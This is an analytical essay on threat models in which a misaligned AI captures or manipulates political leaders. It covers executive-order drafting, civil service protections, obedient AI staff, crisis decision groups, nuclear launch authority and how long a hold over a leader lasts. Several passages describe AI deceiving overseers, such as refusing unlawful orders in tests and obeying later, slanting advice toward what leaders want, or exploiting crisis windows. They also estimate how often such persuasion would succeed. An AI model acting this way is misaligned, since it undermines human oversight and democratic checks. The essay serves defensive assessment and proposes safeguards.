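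Agencies also shape orders before the president signs them. For the book *By Executive Order*, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige examined a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 orders issued from 1937 to 2004. According to Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, he found that departments and agencies had done most of the drafting for about six in ten. Half the orders took more than 33 days to prepare, and one took 1,646. He also found 237 proposed orders in the archives that no president issued. The most common reason was dissent within the bureaucracy, which stopped 37.1 percent of them.

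*By Quasi-Legislative Order*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, cites Rudalevige's observation that delay is sometimes deliberate and sometimes just the result of having many participants. An assessor who treats every late order as a sign of independent officials will therefore overestimate this check.

A captured president could avoid the drafting stage by writing orders with an AI and a few aides, which would be faster and let fewer people see the order in advance. But some agencies might respond less to such an order. Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, studied 103 orders from 1988 to 2004 and found that agencies the law shields more from presidential control responded less than other agencies to orders drafted without them.

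All of these data end by 2011, and the process has changed since. Rudalevige (2026) writes in *Swept Away* that many of Trump's second-term orders, including one about weak water pressure in showers, seemed exempt from the usual internal objections. Congress had also voted by wide margins to ban TikTok, and the Supreme Court had upheld the law, but Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it. An order to stop doing something needs little cooperation. If an AI wants a ministry to build something, thousands of people can slow the work down, but if it wants a safety rule to go unenforced, inspectors only have to stop enforcing it.

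### Changes to the US civil service

Officials object more readily when they can't easily be fired for it. Most career staff in the US government have a right to notice before dismissal and can appeal to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump revived a plan to remove these rights from staff who influence policy, under a category called Schedule Policy/Career. E&E News' *Trump rule aims to ease firings of feds who ‘thwart’ him* links the plan to complaints that civil servants had slowed his first-term agenda.

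The rule that put the plan into effect came out in February 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that the rule takes away both notice and appeal. Whistleblowers in these jobs also lose an outside investigator, and the employing agencies will enforce the ban on retaliation themselves, according to OPM (2026), the government's personnel office. An official who reports a strange order may therefore have to seek protection from the agency that is carrying it out. Officials can be removed for "subversion of presidential directives", according to EPI, a think tank. A manager could apply that phrase to lawful objection as well as to concealment.

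On 3 June 2026 Trump moved the first jobs into the category. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) counts over 4,800 positions, held by about 8,000 people. The government had originally expected 50,000, about 2 percent of its workforce; the actual share is around 0.3 percent. But 97 percent of the positions are at or above the highest grade of the general pay scale, and they include many managers and lawyers, the people most likely to be asked whether an order is legal. Unions and other groups have sued. Bednar suspects the administration started small to improve its chances in court and will add more positions later.

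The White House defends the change as democratic control. Its *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* states that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and that hiring will still depend on merit. Elected presidents have a fair complaint if staff they cannot dismiss obstruct lawful policies. But a rule that makes officials more responsive to the president does so equally if a misaligned AI has captured that president.

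The administration has also dismissed career staff outside the new category, citing only the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution. In the case of the prosecutor Maurene Comey, Judge Jesse Furman could find no example of such a dismissal between the civil service laws of 1883 and 1978, according to SDNY Blog. In October he ruled that these firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner 2026, in *Judge*). CFO reports that a judge in another case rejected the claim that the president has unlimited power to remove lower-ranking officers.

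Higher courts may disagree. In June 2026, the Supreme Court let the president dismiss a member of an independent commission at will in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the court left open whether presidents can directly remove officials whom agency leaders appoint. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was broad enough to give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

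Applicants for federal jobs also had to write an essay about how they would advance the president's orders, until a judge blocked the question in September 2026. The judge could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to Wagner's *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (2026).

Officials who win in court may still be out of their jobs for more than a year, and their colleagues will know this. Officials' objections are therefore probably a weaker check than in 2024, especially among senior staff, but nobody has yet measured whether officials object less often. Soldiers follow different rules, so an assessor has to examine the armed forces separately.

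### AI workers who always obey

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. Even dictators now need soldiers, civil servants and other workers, who can all refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do this work might be loyal to a single leader. That leader would then not need anyone else's support, and strikes or mass resignations would achieve little.

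The authors do not expect AI to be blindly loyal by default, since there will be pressure to make it follow the law, but they describe how it could still become loyal to a leader. In one scenario, a country under threat rushes to deploy military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. In another, a popular president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields and, in the military case, robots that can fully replace soldiers.

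Replacing even some officials with obedient AI systems would make an unlawful order more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order has to pass through five officials, each with an independent 20 percent chance of stopping it. It gets through 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If AI systems that always obey replace three of the five, it gets through 64 percent of the time (0.8²). In Seoul, a system that approved flight requests automatically would have let the helicopters through at once.

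AI could also make the check stronger. If the three systems are copies of one model that refuses 95 percent of unlawful orders, and all three refuse the same ones, only about 3 percent get through. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules requiring such refusals, and buying military AI from several suppliers. But a misaligned model might refuse unlawful orders in tests and later obey the ones that serve its aims, which would bring the figure back to 64 percent.

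If that model also advises the leader, it may have little need to capture anyone. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that power tends to move to whoever selects the ruler's information and drafts the decisions, even though the ruler keeps the formal right to decide. In Tang China, emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports the throne saw first. By this account, the implementation gap would remain with AI staff, but it would lie between the leader and the AI. The government would do what the AI intended, and the leader might not notice the difference.

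Niu also finds that countries with more capable and more digital governments have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the size of their AI sectors. Niu reads this as a sign that such governments absorb failures internally, where outsiders can't object. These governments may also have fewer failures, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the data.

One objection to the whole argument is that people have to install the systems that would replace officials. Engineers, procurement officers and generals would all see a system being built to obey one person, and they could resist in every way that officials can now. This obstacle is real, but it is weaker if each step looks like ordinary efficiency. Physical work is another obstacle, because guarding a door is much harder to automate than drafting or approving documents. A leader who wants to arrest a parliament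 will therefore probably depend on people for longer than one who wants to change a regulation.

A ministry whose output holds steady while fewer people can stop an order would be better evidence that AI is removing the check officials provide than falling staff numbers alone. US science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026, according to a Partnership for Public Service report cited by AIP, but cuts on that scale can just mean that less work gets done. An assessor can trace a few recent orders from signature to effect, count the points where a person could have refused, and repeat the count a year later. The written instructions given to government AI systems matter too, particularly whether they put the leader's wishes above the law and who can change them without a second approval. The most direct test is to send a plainly unlawful order down the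 chain as an unannounced exercise and see whether anyone, human or AI, stops it and reports it.

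## Who decides in a crisis

A crisis can cut the number of people involved in a decision from dozens to a handful without any change in the law. A country whose institutions would normally restrain a captured leader may therefore be vulnerable for a few days or weeks.

Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008) reprints a 1993 paper in which Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin describe a crisis as combining severe threat, great uncertainty and pressure to decide quickly. Normal procedure, which sends a proposal through several layers of officials, is too slow and relies on routines that don't fit an unfamiliar threat. Leaders tend to turn to the few people they trust most and to put off criticism until the danger has passed. Secrecy shrinks the group further, since anyone who knows about a planned raid might leak it.

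The centralisation thesis is the expectation that crises concentrate power at the top. Driskell and Salas describe it as one of the most often cited propositions in research on organisations. Power may move from many officials to a few, from local to national government, or from parliament to an executive with emergency powers.

An AI that wants a decision adopted has an easier time when fewer people must agree. Suppose it has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each person. It succeeds about 0.03 percent of the time if five people must agree (0.2⁵) and 4 percent of the time if only two must (0.2²). If a government makes one such decision a day, with two people deciding on ten days of the year and five on the rest, those ten days account for about 78 percent of the AI's expected successes. Blocking a decision becomes harder, however, because fewer people can veto it. Mass persuasion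 gains little from a secret crisis, since voters usually hear about the decision after it has taken effect.

### Crises that spread decisions out

't Hart and colleagues argued that the thesis relied too heavily on international confrontations, where researchers had studied presidents and their closest advisers and paid little attention to anyone below them. They also looked at riots, accidents and disasters, and found seven other patterns.

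| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informal decentralisation | Others take over without a formal change of authority | Apollo 13's astronauts took a larger role after the explosion on board |
| Formal decentralisation | Rules give others authority in advance | Some US commanders could order nuclear retaliation if an attack destroyed Washington |
| Bureaucratic politics | Agencies compete and bargain | The US armed services fought over the planning of the Iran hostage rescue |
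| Non-decision | Leaders fail to decide, or choose not to | A Belgian minister left decisions to officials on the spot during the 1985 Heysel stadium disaster |
| Paralysis | Overwhelmed leaders do nothing | Amsterdam's mayor ignored urgent calls for help during unrest in 1966 |
| Situational dominance | People on the spot act without waiting for orders | East German border guards opened the Berlin Wall in 1989 |
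| Strategic evasion | Leaders insist that others are responsible | The British government treated the 1984–85 miners' strike as a matter of law and order |

The most powerful person in a crisis may also be someone other than the head of government. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, the Watergate scandal took up most of President Richard Nixon's attention, and he left much of the crisis to his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. When Kissinger suggested a nuclear alert to deter the Soviet Union, Nixon quickly agreed. An AI with influence over Kissinger might have achieved more that month than one with influence over Nixon.

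't Hart and colleagues suggest that whether decisions centralise in a crisis depends partly on how little time people think they have and on how the organisation worked beforehand. Under great time pressure, they expect the leaders of a rigid hierarchy to centralise further while its staff on the ground freeze. In a more flexible organisation, they expect people lower down to take over. When there is more time, they expect rivalry between agencies to return. These are hypotheses supported by selected cases, which show that centralisation isn't universal but not how often it fails to occur. Perceived time matters for AI because a system that writes a leader's briefings could make a decision seem more urgent than it is.

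Influence within the small group can also go to whoever knows most. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes an experiment with 40 teams, each made up of a leader, an expert and a member without power. The person named most influential was more likely to be the expert when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. Teams of three volunteers are very different from a war cabinet, but an AI that knows more than anyone else in the room might gain influence in the same way.

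Whoever drafts the options has influence too. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* finds that US presidents had the most power in crises and when choosing among options, but that bargaining between agencies better explained which options reached them. An assessor who watches only the final meeting could miss the influence of an AI that helped draft the options.

### Kennedy's committee in 1962

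Members of a small group can still seriously disagree. In October 1962, after a US spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, President John F. Kennedy gathered advisers later known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. They debated in secret for six days before he told the public. At first they disagreed even about how serious the threat was. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that it made little difference whether a Soviet missile came from Cuba or from Moscow, while Kennedy and others thought the sites called for a quick response. Kennedy leaned toward bombing the sites on the first day but had chosen a naval blockade by the sixth.

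Secrecy helped during the Cuban missile crisis because it gave Kennedy's advisers time to argue before the public demanded action. An adviser, human or AI, who had convinced Kennedy on the first day that he had only hours left might have persuaded him to order the air strike. But debate is a weaker safeguard against false information that everyone shares. The advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, and they could not have discovered this by arguing among themselves.

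### The raid on Venezuela

On 3 January 2026, US forces struck targets across Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. They took the couple to New York to face drug-trafficking and weapons charges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro* (2026). Hulme, Irajpanah and Kenealy note in *Measuring Congressional Sentiment Toward the Maduro Strike* (2026) that the raid involved more than 150 aircraft and followed about 35 lethal strikes in a months-long campaign.

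Trump said the armed forces had acted "at my direction", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (2026). Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, White House adviser Stephen Miller, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke or met regularly in the weeks before the operation, sometimes daily, and often met Trump too. A Trump adviser told Axios that Miller was much more inclined than Rubio to bomb.

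US forces planned the raid to capture Maduro for months and practised in a replica of his safe house, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* (2026). DT Next's article of the same title reports that officials approved the first launches at around 4:30 p.m. on 2 January. Trump gave the final order from his Florida club at 10:46 p.m. Bad weather had already delayed the raid by several days, and one official said it could have slipped to mid-January.

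Lack of time therefore cannot explain why Congress had no part in the decision. Rubio said the White House briefed some congressional leaders after the operation began, according to WBHM's *Top Republicans praise Venezuela operation as some lawmakers question legal authority*. RNZ (2026) reports that Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, said Rubio and Hegseth had told senators a few weeks earlier that the aim was not regime change. PolitiFact notes that the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to consult Congress before hostilities "in every possible instance", but lawmakers can hardly enforce this for an operation they don't know about.

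A leak of the plan to remove Maduro could have gotten soldiers killed, which was a serious reason for secrecy. But leaving out Congress did not keep the plan secure. Prosecutors later charged a US soldier with using classified information to bet on Maduro's removal.

Congress responded within a week, but to little effect. On 8 January the Senate voted 52–47, with five Republicans in favour, to advance a resolution limiting further attacks on Venezuela. The resolution had almost no chance of becoming law because Trump would have had to sign it, according to WTTW News' *Senate Rejects Trump’s Military Threats Against Venezuela With War Powers Vote* (2026). Trump and Rubio then appealed personally to the five Republicans. One of them, Josh Hawley, said Trump had told him the measure "really ties my hands", PBS reported.

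On 14 January Hawley and another of the five, Todd Young, switched sides, and Vice President JD Vance broke the 50–50 tie against the resolution (The Washington Times, 2026). In return, Young got a letter from Rubio promising that Trump would seek approval before any major military operation in Venezuela, "circumstances permitting" (Al Jazeera's *US Senate defeats war powers resolution designed to rein in Trump*). Even if the resolution had become law, it could only have limited later actions, because Maduro had already been in American custody for 11 days.

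### The questions to Grok

Nine months later, TIME magazine reported in Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026) that Trump had discussed Maduro's capture with a chatbot. According to an official who was present, Trump spent hours during a December 2025 Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, about his presidency and legacy. Kimmins (2026), in *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*, adds that Trump asked how Venezuelans might react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many would probably celebrate.

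If the anonymous official is right, Trump asked Grok a question about war a few weeks before ordering the attack. But the operation took months to plan, and Trump had senior advisers who favoured force. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. Nor is there any sign that Grok had aims of its own. Its answer was also fairly obvious, since Maduro was widely known to be unpopular.

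Trump's reaction afterwards may matter more. When Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated the arrest, he reportedly came away thinking that Grok was "ingenious". Barnes expected deference to an AI to begin this way, with correct answers that the user can check. A forecast of street celebrations is easy to check within a day, but getting it right is weak evidence that the chatbot could answer the much harder question of how Venezuela would fare under American pressure.

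On 28 October 2026 two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about the report. They argued that any official questions he or his staff put to chatbots, and the answers, are presidential records that the law requires him to preserve (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). They also asked for a briefing by 11 November on his use of AI. A White House official told Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law", which leaves open whether it counts conversations with chatbots as required records. Without records of those conversations, outsiders cannot check how Trump worded his questions or what else Grok told him.

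The letter also cites a CNN report of a more direct danger. The US military was preparing to intercept a Chinese ship, which an intelligence report said was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. The mistake reached people at the top without their having to consult an AI themselves, and it came to light only because someone checked the source in time.

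### Advice tilted toward what leaders want to believe

An AI can mislead a leader without any plan to gain power. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an adviser that knows more than the person it advises and cares about both being accurate and how well off that person feels. It therefore tilts its advice toward what the person would like to believe.

As a simplified example, suppose a raid has an even chance of going well, and the AI knows which way it will go. An honest AI predicts success only when the raid will succeed. A biased one also predicts success in half of the cases where the raid will fail. A leader who trusts the biased AI completely treats success as certain whenever it gives a favourable answer. A leader who allows for the bias puts the chance of success after a favourable answer at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 67 percent. That estimate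 is correct, but the leader has still learned less than they would have from an honest AI.

In the full model, better-informed people receive more accurate and less tilted advice. The tilt is most harmful when people's wishes and prior beliefs diverge, as when a president wants a raid but doubts it will work. In a crisis, a leader who has shut out most experts may be both poorly informed and eager for reassurance. There is no evidence that this happened with Grok, whose forecast of celebrations was right.

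Egorov and Sonin also show that varying a person's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how far an AI's advice responds to the facts. Before a crisis, a government could ask its systems the same question twice, once for an imaginary leader who wants to attack and once for one who does not. If the forecasts differ, the system is probably trying to please the leader. A misaligned AI that gives everyone the same slanted forecast would pass this test, so the government would also need to compare its forecasts with what happens.

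### Marking temporary vulnerability

An assessor can keep a dated record of periods when fewer people than usual control a decision. The record should start with which emergency powers exist, who can invoke them, and whom the leader has to tell beforehand. A duty to report afterwards offers little protection against a single irreversible act. The raid on Caracas was over in one night, well within the 60 days that the War Powers Resolution generally allows before a president has to end hostilities Congress hasn't approved.

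The record should also list who is actually in the room, including deputies who draft options and visitors with no government post. Musk, for example, had left his government role months before the December meeting. Minutes and press accounts of earlier crises are a better guide to who attends than an official chart. The assessor needs to know which AI systems each person or their staff use, which is harder to find out for informal advisers. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* concentrates on government officials because transparency and freedom-of-information rules often reveal more about them than about politicians and advisers outside government.

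The record should also give the date on which each power lapses and who can extend it. Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. President Charles de Gaulle invoked them when French generals in Algeria attempted a coup in April 1961. The coup collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September. US national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. The assessor should keep a period marked until the usual people are back in the meetings, even if the formal powers end sooner.

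Even when a plan must stay secret, a government can agree in advance on a few outsiders who must be told before it starts. US law already lets presidents limit advance notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders from both parties. Requiring the same notice for raids like the one in Venezuela would add few people who could leak the plan, and some of them would have good reason to ask where the president's information came from.

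## Who can order a nuclear launch

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order does not need the agreement of Congress or military leaders, and neither can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service. This authority covers a first strike as well as retaliation, because the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The president may consult the defence secretary, the country's top military officer (the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff), the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, or allied governments, but does not have to consult them or follow their advice.

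The president's authority to order a nuclear launch began partly as a check on the armed forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how an army general drafted the order to bomb Hiroshima and the secretary of war approved it, with little involvement from President Truman. Truman took control of nuclear use in August 1945, and the National Security Council made the president's authority official policy in 1948. Eisenhower later let some commanders use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president. The last such formal permission appears to have ended in 1992.

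Sole authority is safer than letting several people each order a launch alone. Suppose an AI had an independent 1 percent chance of getting any given person to order one. The chance of at least one launch order would be 1 percent if only the president had that power, but 9.6 percent if the president and nine commanders each had it.

### Checking that an order is genuine

Many people handle a launch order, but most of them check only whether it really comes from the president. The president picks a strike option from a book that a military aide carries nearby, then reads out a code from a plastic card to prove his or her identity to a command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon. The centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the message's authentication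 codes with codes from their own safes. The message is too short to include the president's reasons, so the crews have almost no basis for judging whether the order is wise.

A few reluctant officers could not stop a missile launch. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them. If each crew independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, at least two would turn their keys 81 percent of the time. Crews can launch land-based missiles about two minutes after receiving the order and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

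If missiles are already on their way, analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the US coast perhaps half that. Satellites detect the launch almost at once, but ground radars may need about 10 minutes to confirm it, and the mechanical steps take up more of the time. The president could also wait, since US missiles on submarines might well survive the attack. An adviser who insisted that the weapons had to be used immediately or lost would be hiding that option.

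### The duty to refuse an illegal order

Officers must refuse illegal orders. Under the laws of armed conflict, an attack must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected order should ask the president for more information and not simply say "no".

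Such questions could take up a lot of time if there was no crisis, and that delay is probably the best protection against a president who decides one morning to start a war. They would offer much less protection during an apparent attack. Military lawyers have also already reviewed the prepared options, so an officer who receives one can't easily call it illegal in itself. The officer could still question whether the situation justifies it, but would be relying on intelligence reports to judge. A false report that an enemy is about to strike could make an illegal attack look necessary to everyone in the chain of command, and to the lawyers.

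The Pentagon is also increasing the number of nuclear options available to the president, according to testimony by Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, published in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). More options might let a president avoid an enormous strike, but they might also make a small one seem acceptable.

### Informal checks in 1974 and 2021

Senior officials have reportedly tried twice to add their own check. In the first story, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger worried about President Nixon's state of mind in the days before Nixon resigned in August 1974, and told the military to check any unusual orders with him before acting. Pearls and Irritations, an Australian policy journal, traces this to a Washington Post article of 22 August 1974, which reported that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had watched to ensure that nobody gave orders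 "outside the normal chain of command". That phrase doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and the historian Gil Troy suspects that Schlesinger leaked the story himself. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* rejects the idea that he thwarted possible orders from Nixon. Without a written instruction to confirm the story, the episode shouldn't count as proof that such a check has ever worked.

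The second case is much better documented. On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, phoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask about President Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. In *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, a memo to Congress, Milley (2021) wrote that he told her the president is the sole launch authority but does not launch alone. He then went over the procedures with senior staff, including a watch officer from the Pentagon's command centre. A defence official confirmed to PBS that, at a meeting with nuclear commanders that month, Milley had the participants agree to call him about any nuclear order.

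People dispute whether Milley overstepped at this meeting. According to The Japan Times (2021), a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa says he asked each officer to agree aloud and treated the answers as an oath. Milley wrote that he had never tried to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command. *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) notes that Pentagon guidelines include the chairman in the discussion before an attack, though the law gives him no command over it.

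Milley's memo also describes a "decision conference", in which the defence secretary, the chairman, a lawyer and others verify the president's order and discuss whether it is legal and proportionate. The memo calls this conference required, but its members can only advise, and the procedures rest on directives that a president can change. Milley's reminder made it more likely that one more person would ask questions. But communications pass through the chairman "unless otherwise directed", so a president who had noticed could have told the commanders to leave Milley out. On the same day, a group of lawmakers went further in a letter released by the Office of Sen. Markey (2021). They asked Milley and the acting defence secretary to promise not to carry out any nuclear order from Trump, a promise that would have stopped a justified order too.

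### Britain, Russia and India

Britain also leaves the decision to one person, the prime minister. Each new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Nobody else is supposed to read them, and they stay in the submarines' safes until the next prime minister replaces them. An AI that helped a prime minister think through those letters could influence a launch years later, even if there was no crisis when it gave its advice.

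Russia's published doctrine gives the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have briefcases like the president's for sending launch orders, and outside experts disagree about whether a launch also requires one of their briefcases. If it does, the check is still weak, because the president appoints both officials. Vladimir Putin reportedly consulted only a few people before invading Ukraine, including the then defence minister and chief of the general staff, and neither is known to have tried to stop him.

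India's rules look more collective. In 2003 its government announced that only the Political Council of its Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister, can authorise nuclear use. A second council, under the national security adviser, supplies information and carries out the decision. The announcement gave no voting rule, so the Political Council might restrain a captured prime minister or merely approve a decision already made. India has also pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a chemical or biological attack.

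### Proposals to change the American rule

The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Senator Ed Markey and six colleagues introduced in January 2025, would ban spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. Markey also drafted it as an amendment to the defence bill for 2026. Supporters can argue that nobody needs to strike first within ten minutes, so Congress has time to vote. Opponents worry that the debate would warn an enemy, and that allies who depend on American protection would trust it less. Lawyers also disagree about whether Congress may limit a commander-in-chief in this way, a question that the Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* calls unresolved.

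Congress has already paid for the missiles and their crews, so a spending ban couldn't physically prevent a launch. It would mainly make it plainly illegal to order a first strike without a declaration of war. An officer can check whether Congress has declared war without seeing secret intelligence. That is much easier than judging whether an attack is proportionate, and much harder for an AI to falsify. The officer would still have to refuse the order. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) argue in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* that Trump defied Congress over the war with Iran. A president prepared to do that might also order a first strike without a declaration.

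A second bill, the *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, would require the defence secretary's consent to a first strike, certified to congressional leaders no more than seven days beforehand. The office of Rep. Scott Peters, its sponsor, says the secretary would certify that the strike is valid and legal, and argues that the Constitution allows Congress to require this. Certification would be much faster than a declaration of war and easier to keep secret. But presidents choose their defence secretaries and can dismiss them, so a president could look for an acting secretary who would sign. A second person also adds little protection if both believe the same false briefing, as with veto players who share an adviser, so the secretary would need a separate source of information.

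Both bills leave the president free to retaliate. This makes sense for deterrence, because if a second person could forbid retaliation, an AI or an enemy could block it by winning over either person. But it also means that false evidence of a nuclear attack could get around either rule. According to the summary on CongressDocket, the restriction in Markey's bill depends on whether someone has confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or its allies, so it matters a great deal who confirms the strike and what data they use.

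The war with Iran renewed interest in these limits. In April 2026, Rep. Gabe Vasquez's office announced his support for the certification bill as a way to prevent a nuclear strike on Iran. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape' in Iran* that the war had increased the risk of a president using nuclear weapons unwisely. Although a 2023 poll cited by Knight-Boyle found 61 percent of Americans somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority, neither bill has left committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

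### Keeping humans in control

Governments have also promised that a machine will not make the decision. The US nuclear policy review of 2022, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A US defence law for 2025 states as policy that AI should not weaken the principle that a launch requires positive human action. Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

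These promises deal with an AI that launches weapons itself. If an AI instead convinces a president that an attack is under way, a human still decides whether to launch, which breaks none of the promises. The American wording comes closest to covering this case because it includes "informing", but an analyst's approval of an AI's summary would arguably satisfy it even if the analyst never saw the underlying data.

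Human judgment in the launch process helps most when the person has independent grounds for doubt. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and ground radar had not confirmed this one. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

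US warning systems compare two kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that an error in one is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on a given day, and the errors were independent, both would give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days. If one AI interpreted both sensors and had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of reporting an attack that wasn't there, the risk would be a thousand times higher. A person who could see the raw readings from at least one sensor and speak directly to the president would restore much of the protection.

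### How much weight to give this case

A nuclear launch is the strongest example for the argument that capturing a few leaders beats mass persuasion. One person decides, the public has no say, and courts and legislatures cannot undo the result. Removing an unfit president would take too long to prevent a launch.

A nuclear war would serve few aims. An AI that wants more computing power needs chip factories, power stations and people to run them, and a large war would destroy many of these. The danger comes mainly from an AI whose goal requires mass destruction, or one that expects to survive a war that ruins its rivals. Launch authority is also a poor guide to how much control a leader has over ordinary policy. A president can order a strike in minutes but needs Congress to repeal a safety law and thousands of officials to build a data centre.

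An assessor should therefore assess nuclear launch separately and not let it raise the estimate for capture in general. Even a tiny probability can justify a lot of protection. If an AI had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a war that killed 100 million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. That would be a good reason to pay for a warning channel that does not use AI, but it would not help to decide whether a parliament should worry more about the capture of its ministers or the persuasion of its voters.

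## How long a hold over a leader lasts and what ends it

An AI loses its hold over a leader when the leader loses office or stops trusting the AI. Most leaders are not in office for long. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a dataset of the people who actually ruled 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. Their median time in office was 729 days, or about two years. The mean was 1,523 days, just over four years, because a few rulers stayed for decades. The longest-serving 5 percent stayed for more than 16 years, and the shortest-serving 5 percent for less than three weeks.

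### The yearly chance of losing the leader

Median tenure counts every leader equally, including caretakers who lasted a month. A leader in power today is more likely to be a long-serving one, because long-serving leaders are in office more of the time. Yearly turnover is therefore a better starting point for an assessor. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used Archigos to calculate that 19.2 percent of leaders change in an average year. The rate is 26.9 percent in the 35 countries that were democracies throughout their data and 5.5 percent in the 29 that were always autocracies. If those rates stayed constant, the average leader would last 3.7 years in a democracy (1 ÷ 0.269) and 18 years in an autocracy (1 ÷ 0.055).

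The same rates give the chance that a leader whom an AI wins over today will still be in office later. The last two rows of the table add an invented 20 percent chance each year that the leader drops the AI.

| | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy: leader still in office | 53% | 21% | 4% |
| Autocracy: leader still in office | 89% | 75% | 57% |
| Democracy: leader in office and still trusts the AI | 34% | 7% | 0.5% |
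| Autocracy: leader in office and still trusts the AI | 57% | 25% | 6% |

At these rates, half of democratic leaders have left office after 2.2 years and half of autocrats after 12. *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* (2012), a blog analysis of Archigos, measured the half-lives directly and got similar figures, about 2 years for leaders chosen in competitive elections and 12 for absolute monarchs. The table also suggests that an AI's hold over a democratic leader will probably end because the leader leaves office, while its hold over the leader of a stable autocracy is more likely to end because the leader stops trusting it.

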